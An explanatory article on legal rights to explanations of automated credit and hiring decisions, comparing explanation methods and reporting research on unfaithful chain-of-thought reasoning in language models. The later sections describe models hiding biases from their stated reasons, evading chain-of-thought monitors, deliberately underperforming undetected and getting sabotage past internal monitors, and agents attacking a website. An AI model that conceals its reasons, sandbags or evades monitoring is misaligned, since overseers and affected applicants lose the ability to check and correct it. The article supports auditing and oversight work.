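Australian law obliges federal agencies to publish the rules and practices they apply when they make decisions about the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees this duty, tested whether an ordinary person could find out from an agency's website if it made automated decisions. Its staff took 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions, read their publication plans and AI transparency statements, and ran simple keyword searches. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* gives the results:

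- 4 agencies (17%) disclosed that they use automated decision-making
- 9 (39%) referred to it without confirming that they use it
- 10 (43%) did not mention it
- none had published guidelines or a policy on it

The 17% may understate disclosure among agencies that automate decisions, because an agency with permission to automate may not be doing so. OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they automate, but it found outside evidence that at least two do besides the four that disclosed it. The share that disclosed it is two thirds if only those six automate decisions, and 17% if all 23 do. The finding on policies is firmer. Even the four agencies that disclosed automation, which include the tax office and Services Australia, named services where they use or may use it without making clear how it works in practice.

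One regulator said on its website that it does not use AI in its decisions without human oversight. Its online portal also uses software to calculate fees, but OAIC learned this only from the explanatory statement to a piece of legislation. The website may have been accurate, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but it would have misled readers. OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every type of automation they use, from simple calculators to machine learning.

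In Australia, an agency may not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known about the rule. To invoke this protection, however, she has to discover the rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information. According to techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*, OAIC's research found that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when automated decisions that could affect them use their personal information.

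Some governments also keep public registers of their algorithms. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. Their entries describe a system's purpose, the data it uses, how it processes them, the risks and the role of staff. The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers similar details, along with the system's owner and supplier, the reasons for using it and any impact assessments. Central government departments have had to publish these records since 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025.

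Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, warn that municipal registers can encourage "ethics theater", in which a city displays a few systems while more troubling uses of software in welfare go unexamined. A register is useful to a journalist or councillor who wants to know what a city has bought, but much less useful to a refused applicant. It describes systems rather than individual decisions, so she can't tell whether one of them handled her case. Private lenders don't appear in these registers.

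She is more likely to find out from a notice addressed to her. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. That duty has been postponed to 2 December 2027. Until then, European applicants depend mainly on data protection law.

### The right to "meaningful information"

Three articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, require companies to inform people about automated decisions. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from another source, such as a credit register, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require the company to disclose that it makes solely automated decisions with significant effects, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic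 involved" and the expected consequences for the person.

A notice under Article 13 comes before any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. An applicant can make a request under Article 15 after the refusal, and the lender must then also supply a copy of the applicant's data, normally within a month.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether this gave anyone a right to an explanation of her own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that it did not. The word "explanation" appears in the regulation's introductory recitals but not in its binding articles, and they thought the articles required only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information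 is hardly meaningful if it doesn't help a person use her other rights.

The EU's highest court settled this question in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

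CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. His list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. He also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

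The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use either.

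The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept an explanation that told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It also held that if the agency's "actual" assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty slightly more generously than the key paragraph of the judgment does. According to the release, a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them.

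The Court objects to formulas that people can't follow. The lender's formula is one line long, so a letter that printed it with the applicant's own figures filled in would probably be acceptable. The phrase "equal weighting" is easy to understand, but nobody can use it to check or dispute a score.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details would reveal a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out any such blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the company must disclose to the applicant. Data protection authorities' staff are bound by professional secrecy, so giving them the information shouldn't reveal it to the company's competitors.

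### When a person takes the decision

The GDPR guarantees this information "at least" for solely automated decisions. If a credit officer at the lender really considers each case, the company may argue that it owes no explanation of the score. Article 86 of the AI Act would close much of this gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Where other EU law already gives her this right, that law applies instead.

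It is uncertain whether Article 86 already applies. The amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published with the changes marked, applies in general from 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), warns companies against assuming that the amendment has postponed everything. If this reading is correct, people have been able to request explanations since August 2026.

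The argument for a later date is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The Act's exemption for existing systems also runs from the new date, 2 December 2027. That exemption appears to cover the high-risk rules generally, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to a system already in service. The later date therefore looks more likely to prevail. A cautious deployer would still answer requests now, but an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027. If the lender's staff chose the formula's weights by hand, the formula is probably not AI under the Act anyway, and the applicant would have to use the GDPR.

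### American refusal letters

Since the 1970s, people refused credit in the United States have had a right to know why, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, this "adverse action notice" must give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. The lender may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

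The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A letter to the applicant with 394 points could therefore read "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form, without mentioning 38% or the threshold of 410. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. These details matter most when the register is wrong, because a short phrase about her debts would not tell her which loan to look for.

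Regulation B has no exception for complicated models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular.

California has added rules for automated decisions beyond credit. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Before a business uses the software on someone's data, it must tell them what the software is for and how it works, and in many cases must let them opt out. Afterwards, people can ask what logic the software applied to their data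 and what the outcome was.

These rules are weaker than the EU's on trade secrets, because a Californian business can leave trade secrets out of its answer without first showing them to a regulator. The rules mention lending, but California's privacy statute exempts most of the data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy and credit reporting law, so a rejected job applicant may gain more from the rules than a refused borrower.

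### Two explanations of one refusal

All these laws leave companies some choice about how to work out the reasons. Two widely used methods give quite different accounts of the same refusal.

Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the facts about her. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the calculation in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players wins together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP. In the lender's case, suppose the average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 30% and has held a job for six years, which gives a score of 420. The method starts with those values, switches them one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and notes how much the score changes at each switch. It does this for every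 possible order and takes the average:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of fact i, n is the number of facts, S is any set of the other facts, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the score when the facts in S have her values and the rest have average values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

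In the lender's formula, changing her income always lowers her score by 12 points, regardless of which facts were changed before it. The calculation therefore reduces to the weight times the difference from the average, which for income is 2 × (34 − 40) = −12. Order matters when facts interact. Suppose the lender took off another 12 points when income was below 36,000 euros and the debt ratio was above 35%. Whichever of the two facts changed second would trigger the deduction. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each would be assigned 6 of those 12 points.

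A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, partly because a company can use it without disclosing its model. If x stands for her facts and x′ for an alternative set, the task is to

find the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) such that score(x′) ≥ 410

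When only one fact changes, this becomes simple arithmetic with the lender's formula:

new value = old value + (410 − 394) / weight

| Fact | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Shapley value | Value that would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 34 | 40 | −12 | 42 |
| Debt ratio | 38% | 30% | −24 | About 32.6% |
| Years in job | 8 | 6 | +10 | 11.2 |
| Score | 394 | 420 | −26 in total | 410 |

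### What each account hides

The Shapley values show that her debts (−24) counted against her twice as much as her income (−12), and that her time in the job helped. They don't include the threshold, so she can't tell from them that lowering her debt ratio to the average would get her the loan, with 418 points, while raising her income to the average would leave her at 406, which is too low.

The values also depend on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose applicants who only just get approved have on average an income of 47,000 euros, a debt ratio of 38% and six years in a job, which gives a score of exactly 410. Compared with them, her income lowers her score by 26 points and her debts don't lower it at all. The facts and the formula are the same, but the lost points now come from her income instead of her debts. The commentary on Regulation B permits comparison either with all applicants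 or with those at or slightly above the passing score, so an American lender could lawfully give either debt or income as the main reason.

The counterfactuals are easier to act on. At her present income, she could reach a debt ratio of 32.6% by paying about 150 euros less a month on her debts. But the figure for income is misleading. It was calculated with her debt ratio fixed at 38%, although the ratio is a share of income and would fall if she earned more. If she kept paying 12,920 euros a year on her debts, an income of about 37,200 euros would bring the ratio down to 34.7% and her score to 410. An applicant who trusted the letter would wait for a rise of 8,000 euros, although about 3,200 would be enough.

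A counterfactual also covers only the routes to approval that the company mentions. Which change counts as "smallest" depends on how the company compares a change in euros with a change in percentage points. If it divides each change by how much that fact typically varies among applicants, debt is the nearer route when incomes vary by 10,000 euros and debt ratios by 8 points, but income is nearer if incomes vary by 20,000 euros instead. The explanation doesn't guarantee that the same change will be enough next year, when the lender may have raised its threshold.

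Some omissions matter more than others. Under the formula that takes 15 points off in certain postcodes, the lender could truthfully tell an applicant with 395 points that she would have got the loan with another 7,500 euros of income, but leave out that she would also have got it if she lived across the road, where the deduction doesn't apply.

Explanation methods can also disagree when they are meant to answer the same question. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular methods for ranking the facts behind a prediction and found that they often disagreed. The data scientists they surveyed commonly chose between them by rules of thumb, since there was no accepted way to decide which was right. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that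 this matters legally because a company and the person it has refused usually want different things from an explanation. If several explanations are technically defensible, the company can choose the one that gives that person the least to object to.

This problem would be smaller if the law fixed the method and the comparison group in advance. A lender could also reduce it voluntarily by giving the applicant both accounts, the recorded data and the source of that data. In this case, all of that would fit in a short letter.

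### The bouncer problem

Everything so far assumes that the lender tells the truth. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, compare a company with a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away because of who the guest is but blames his shoes. The guest can't see the bouncer's rule, so he can't tell whether the reason is true.

A person who receives only one explanation of a decision provably cannot detect that a company is lying about its use of a forbidden fact. For any decision that rests on such a fact, the company can construct another rule that ignores the fact and gives the same decision in that person's case. It can then describe this other rule accurately and claim to have used it.

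The lender could easily do this. The applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, a debt ratio of 30% and four years in her job would score 410, but the postcode deduction brings her down to 395. The lender writes to her that it doesn't use postcodes and that it multiplies the debt ratio by 3.5. She works out 400 + 80 − 105 + 20 = 395, which matches her score. The letter is concise and intelligible, but the explanation in it is false. Even seeing all her own data would not help her, because all of it is consistent with the invented rule.

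She could catch the lender by comparing letters with other people. Her neighbour across the road has identical finances and scored 410, which is impossible if the lender scored both of them with the formula in the letter. But approved applicants get no letter explaining their score, and strangers rarely compare their debts. Le Merrer and Trédan also examined whether an observer could expose the lie by collecting several explanations and looking for contradictions, and found that the chance of success was low in realistic conditions.

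A regulator can check the letter much more easily. The GDPR gives data protection authorities a right to all the information they need from a company, so an authority can demand the scores and data of all 100,000 applicants. If it recomputed the scores with the formula in the letter, the results would not match the company's scores for anyone outside the affected postcodes who has debts. The authority could also submit two test applications that differ only in postcode. The list of other people's scores that the Austrian expert requested for CK would have allowed the same kind of check. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a right to that list, but an authority or court can examine such data and decide how much of it she may see.

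Companies can also deceive regulators, especially those who rely on explanation software. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model with artificial variations of a case. The classifiers detected many of these variations and treated them fairly, so the explanations pointed to harmless facts. A regulator who compares real decisions is harder to fool, because the company would have to change how it treats actual applicants.

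Le Merrer and Trédan's result is a good reason not to rely on individual explanations to uncover discrimination, but it does little to justify abolishing them. An authority can check whether the lender's letters describe its real formula by comparing thousands of files, but the applicant is far more likely than the authority to notice that her record still lists a loan she has already repaid.

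## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be trusted

The lender can send out a false account of its formula only if somebody makes one up, but if it replaces the formula with a language model, it can send out false accounts without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose the model reads the application with the 38% debt ratio, writes a page of reasoning and recommends refusal because "existing obligations leave little room for another loan". The text is clear and refers to the applicant's data, so the lender could paste it into her letter. But an authority can't use the text to recompute the decision, as it could with a formula.

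### How a model comes to write reasons

A language model writes reasons the way it writes everything else, by predicting the next word. Developers call the text a model writes before its answer a "chain of thought", and train "reasoning models" to write long ones. This helps with hard problems because the model can build on intermediate results it has already written down. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares a chain of thought to a tutor helping a student.

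The chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model takes it in as input for each new word. But the application is also part of the input, so an applicant's first name can push the answer towards refusal even when the chain of thought contains nothing about names. If the lender asks for reasons only after the decision, the text is even weaker evidence, because the refusal is already in the input and the model continues it with reasons that would suit a refusal.

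A language model can learn to explain a decision separately from learning to make it. It learns to give reasons largely from human writing, and people who refuse loans write about debts and income whatever their motives. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

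### Changing one fact and reading the reasons

Researchers can seldom trace how a model reached an answer, so they usually infer unfaithful reasoning from inconsistent behaviour, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. The standard test is to change one fact in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that fact.

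The lender could run the test on 2,500 old applications. It makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's, and submits both. Suppose 2,340 pairs get the same decision. In 110 pairs the model approves only the woman, and in 50 only the man. The approval rate for women is then 60 ÷ 2,500 = 2.4 percentage points higher. Some decisions would flip anyway because the model's output is partly random, but random flips should go both ways about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

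z = (110 − 50) / √(110 + 50) ≈ 4.7

Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about twice in a million tests. The lender then reads the model's stated reasoning in the 160 pairs that flipped. If that reasoning cites gender in only eight of them, it leaves out a real influence in most of the cases where gender could have mattered.

Other tests change the reasoning and leave the input alone. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which researchers cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. In work that *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews, models often reached the correct answer despite such changes. This suggests that the answers did not depend on the altered text, but it doesn't show what they did depend on. The same review cites an objection that applies to both kinds of test: they measure whether a model's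 outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured one option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often when the questions were harder. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a lender can't assume that a more detailed explanation is more honest.

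A hint in an exam question is an artificial influence, and it might be reasonable for a model's stated reasons to omit it as too obvious to mention. Results from tests with such hints would matter less for decisions about people if stated reasons included facts like gender more reliably than they include hints.

### Job applicants and borrowers

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whom to interview from real résumés, with the names changed to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With a bare job-screening prompt, the gaps in interview rates stayed small. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage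 points appeared. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written justifications for any mention of race or gender, by keyword and with another language model, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés flipped when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its reasoning for those decisions acknowledged the signal.

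Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole test and included lending. A language model reads a few applications, proposes facts that might sway a decision, and writes paired versions of each application that differ in one of them. The software applies McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of facts it tries. It reports a fact only if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models, it found these influences:

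| Who got approved more often | Models with this unstated influence | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Applicants with better English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Applicants who wrote more formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Religious minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

The religious influence appeared in Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The model's reasoning treated the debt ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the application, and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. Either explanation would look reasonable in a letter. The models' reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs that flipped.

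These differences are small, and the evidence for some of them is thin. About a third of the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues detected across lending, hiring and university admissions have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Their software can also change other details when it rewrites an application. But when they planted secret biases in a model to check the method, it detected 85% of them. Even a difference of two percentage points would affect many people at 100,000 applications a year.

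A model that mentions gender or race is not necessarily fairer than one that doesn't. For one race-related fact, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in 6%. In loan cases, Grok's responses often described such facts as irrelevant to the finances. Arcuschin and colleagues' software counts even a dismissal as a mention, so its results may leave out some biases that still affected Grok's decisions.

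### When the model needs its reasoning

A model can probably judge a résumé or a simple loan application without writing anything down first, so any reasoning it does write may just justify an answer it had in effect already reached. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without working through it in writing, the written reasoning has to contain the steps that matter, and a reader can check them.

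Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with a difficult medical task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about a patient. They looked at cases where the model needed its reasoning because it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis if it answered at once. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, generated at least 1,000 new chains of thought, and compared how often the model got the diagnosis right.

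The calculation would work like this at the lender. Suppose the model refuses an application in 60% of runs when the file includes the postcode, and in 45% when it doesn't. At most 45 of every 60 refusals could have come about without the postcode, so the share that it influenced is at least

R = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 25%

If the postcode influences at least 25% of refusals but appears as a factor in the stated reasoning for only 5%, the reasoning includes that influence at most a fifth as often as it should. Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field about the hormone thyroxine at least 24%, but almost none of the reasoning mentioned either as a factor.

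They also tested at what stage the patient's sex influenced the answer. They took reasoning the model had written without knowing the sex, added the sex at the point where the model had settled on its answer, and measured how far the answer shifted. The shift was only about 7% as large as the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. So most of the influence worked through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. Bürger and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. A fact like the patient's sex may change how much weight the model gives to other facts, as religion seemed to do with the debt ratio. A reader could then see how much weight the model gave those facts, but wouldn't see why.

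The models in these experiments had at most 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven of the most capable reasoning models. They nudged the models towards an answer, either openly or by implication, and used a monitor, a program that reads the reasoning, to look for signs of the nudge. In two of the four kinds of task, the monitor detected implicit nudges 41 to 46 percentage points less often than open ones. The difference was 11 points in the third and close to zero in the fourth. In one kind of task, detection rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to reason through several steps to act on the nudge. Emmons and colleagues therefore seem to be right that a model's reasoning reveals more when the model needs it to complete the task,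 but the monitor still missed about half of these nudges.

When Duzan and Stickland added ordinary instructions against bias, the nudges still shifted the models' answers, but detection fell from 16% to 5%. This should worry any lender that tells its model to ignore gender, because its files would contain fewer traces of bias and its managers might take this as proof that the instruction had worked.

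### An explanation or a clue

Two papers from July 2025, both signed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, seem to disagree about the value of a model's written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this reasoning can mislead, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, call it a new opportunity for AI safety, though a fragile one.

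The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a model's written reasoning. Barez and colleagues ask whether the reasoning explains an answer. Korbak and colleagues want to search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and a search can be useful even if it misses a lot. METR's investigators did something similar when they used the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents to work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes to measure whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers what the reader would need, instead of measuring faithfulness directly.

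In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test because a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of internal operations, and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. When they applied other measures to reasoning that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful, more than half of it counted as faithful for some models. Letting the models write more also greatly increased how often they mentioned the hint.

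This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", which suggests that everything in the text is wrong. The debt ratio may well have counted against the applicant, as stated in the model's reasoning. But an account that is accurate about her debts can still omit the postcode that changed the outcome, and then she won't know she has grounds for a complaint. She needs the account to include the decisive factor, and Zaman and Srivastava don't show that it reliably does.

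The lender can search a model's stated reasoning for signs of discrimination without relying on it as an explanation. If the reasoning for a refusal dwells on the applicant's illness, a credit officer should look at the case, because there is little apparent reason for a model to produce a false discriminatory motive. The mention isn't proof, since the model might have refused her even if she had been well. The officer learns very little from reasoning that doesn't mention illness.

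### Less to read in newer models

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

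OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide something. It found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring only if the flags don't depend on the chain of thought. Otherwise, some of the decrease could reflect less evidence in the chain of thought rather than less misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

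Part of the concern is about architecture. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and can do more computation between one written word and the next. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would take the idea further, until people could no longer follow any of the steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed Korbak and colleagues' paper the year before.

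A language model's design can change without making the model harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma drafts a passage and refines it instead of writing word by word, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, although its chains of thought are shorter. Still, the lender can't assume that the reasoning of next year's model will be as informative as this year's, so it would have to repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model.

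### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, the obvious alternative is to examine what happens inside it. Karvonen and Marks did this after they had found nothing in the written reasoning. They fed a model short texts about invented people, recorded its internal activity, and computed the average for each group. The difference between the averages for men and women gives a "direction" in the model's activity that goes with gender. They then moved the activity for every real résumé to the midpoint on that scale:

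new activity = old activity − (position − midpoint) × direction

For example, if texts about men average 3 on the scale and texts about women average 7, a résumé at 6.5 moves to the midpoint, 5, and the rest of the model's activity stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender together. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

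The edit also helped to identify a cause. In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Race is a more likely explanation than prestige or region, because the edit removed most of the gap using a race direction taken from entirely different texts. Comparing decisions alone would not have distinguished between these explanations, and the models' stated reasons did not help.

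Such evidence still mostly concerns tendencies across many decisions. The lender could rerun a single refused application with the gender direction neutralised, and a switch to approval would be a reason for suspicion. But the direction is an average over a group, so it may include other things correlated with gender, such as typical occupations. The decision might also have flipped on an ordinary rerun. Twenty runs with the edit and twenty without would show how the model tends to treat this application, but not what caused the original refusal. Bürger and colleagues hope that interpretability research will eventually measure influence in individual chains of thought, which their own experiments can't do. The exercise in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw also concerned a general tendency.

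The method also requires white-box access, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only the models whose weights are public, not the commercial ones. And researchers have to think of gender as a possible influence before they look for a gender direction. A broad search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues is more likely to find an unexpected influence, such as formal writing.

### What the lender can claim

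The lender can use the model's text with auditors and applicants as long as it doesn't claim more than the text supports.

| What the lender might state | Is the model's text enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote this before it recommended refusal | Yes, if the log contains the original text | Nothing |
| This case needs a second look, because the reasoning mentions illness | Yes | Nothing to start the review, but the full file to finish it |
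| We refused you because of your debts | No | Reruns of her application with a lower debt ratio |
| Gender plays no part in our decisions | No | Paired tests on many applications, with the size of gap they could have missed |

The lender can offer an auditor the reasoning as part of the record, along with the results of its paired tests. It should also disclose which facts it tested and the smallest difference the tests could detect. A test of 2,500 pairs like the one above could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point. A difference of that size would mean about 250 extra refusals a year for one sex if the lender had 50,000 male and 50,000 female applicants annually.

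The lender could write to an applicant: "We ran your application again 20 times with a debt ratio of 30% instead of 38%, and the system recommended approval in 19 of them." The lender has tested this counterfactual, so it is true whatever reasons the model gave. It doesn't rule out other influences, so the letter shouldn't present debt as the only reason. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's data, and a lender that forwards the model's reasoning untested has no good grounds for claiming to have given one.

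A language model's stated reasons are harder to check when another company supplies the model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on hiring systems that use another company's language model. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The organisation that uses the system then struggles to oversee it, which in turn affects job applicants. Some developers also give customers, such as lenders, only a model-written summary of the chain of thought, which is itself an account written by a model.

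The lender can avoid much of the problem by giving the model a smaller task. The model could read the applicant's letter about a gap in her employment and fill in the field "years in job", while the old formula computes the score. The lender could use the formula to identify the exact reason for a refusal. The model might still misread the letter, but a credit officer can check that by reading it.

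## Human reviewers: when they count and what they catch

A credit officer who checks a language model's reading of an applicant's letter may catch its mistakes. Her review may also change the lender's legal position, because European law restricts solely automated decisions more than decisions people make. A company that cares mainly about its legal position will be tempted to have someone confirm each refusal rather than investigate it, because confirming costs far less.

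### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is an online credit refusal without any human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice treats the provision as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

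A company may leave the decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The lender could therefore operate without regular reviewers, but it would have to show why it needs automation to handle 100,000 applications a year and give refused applicants a human review on request.

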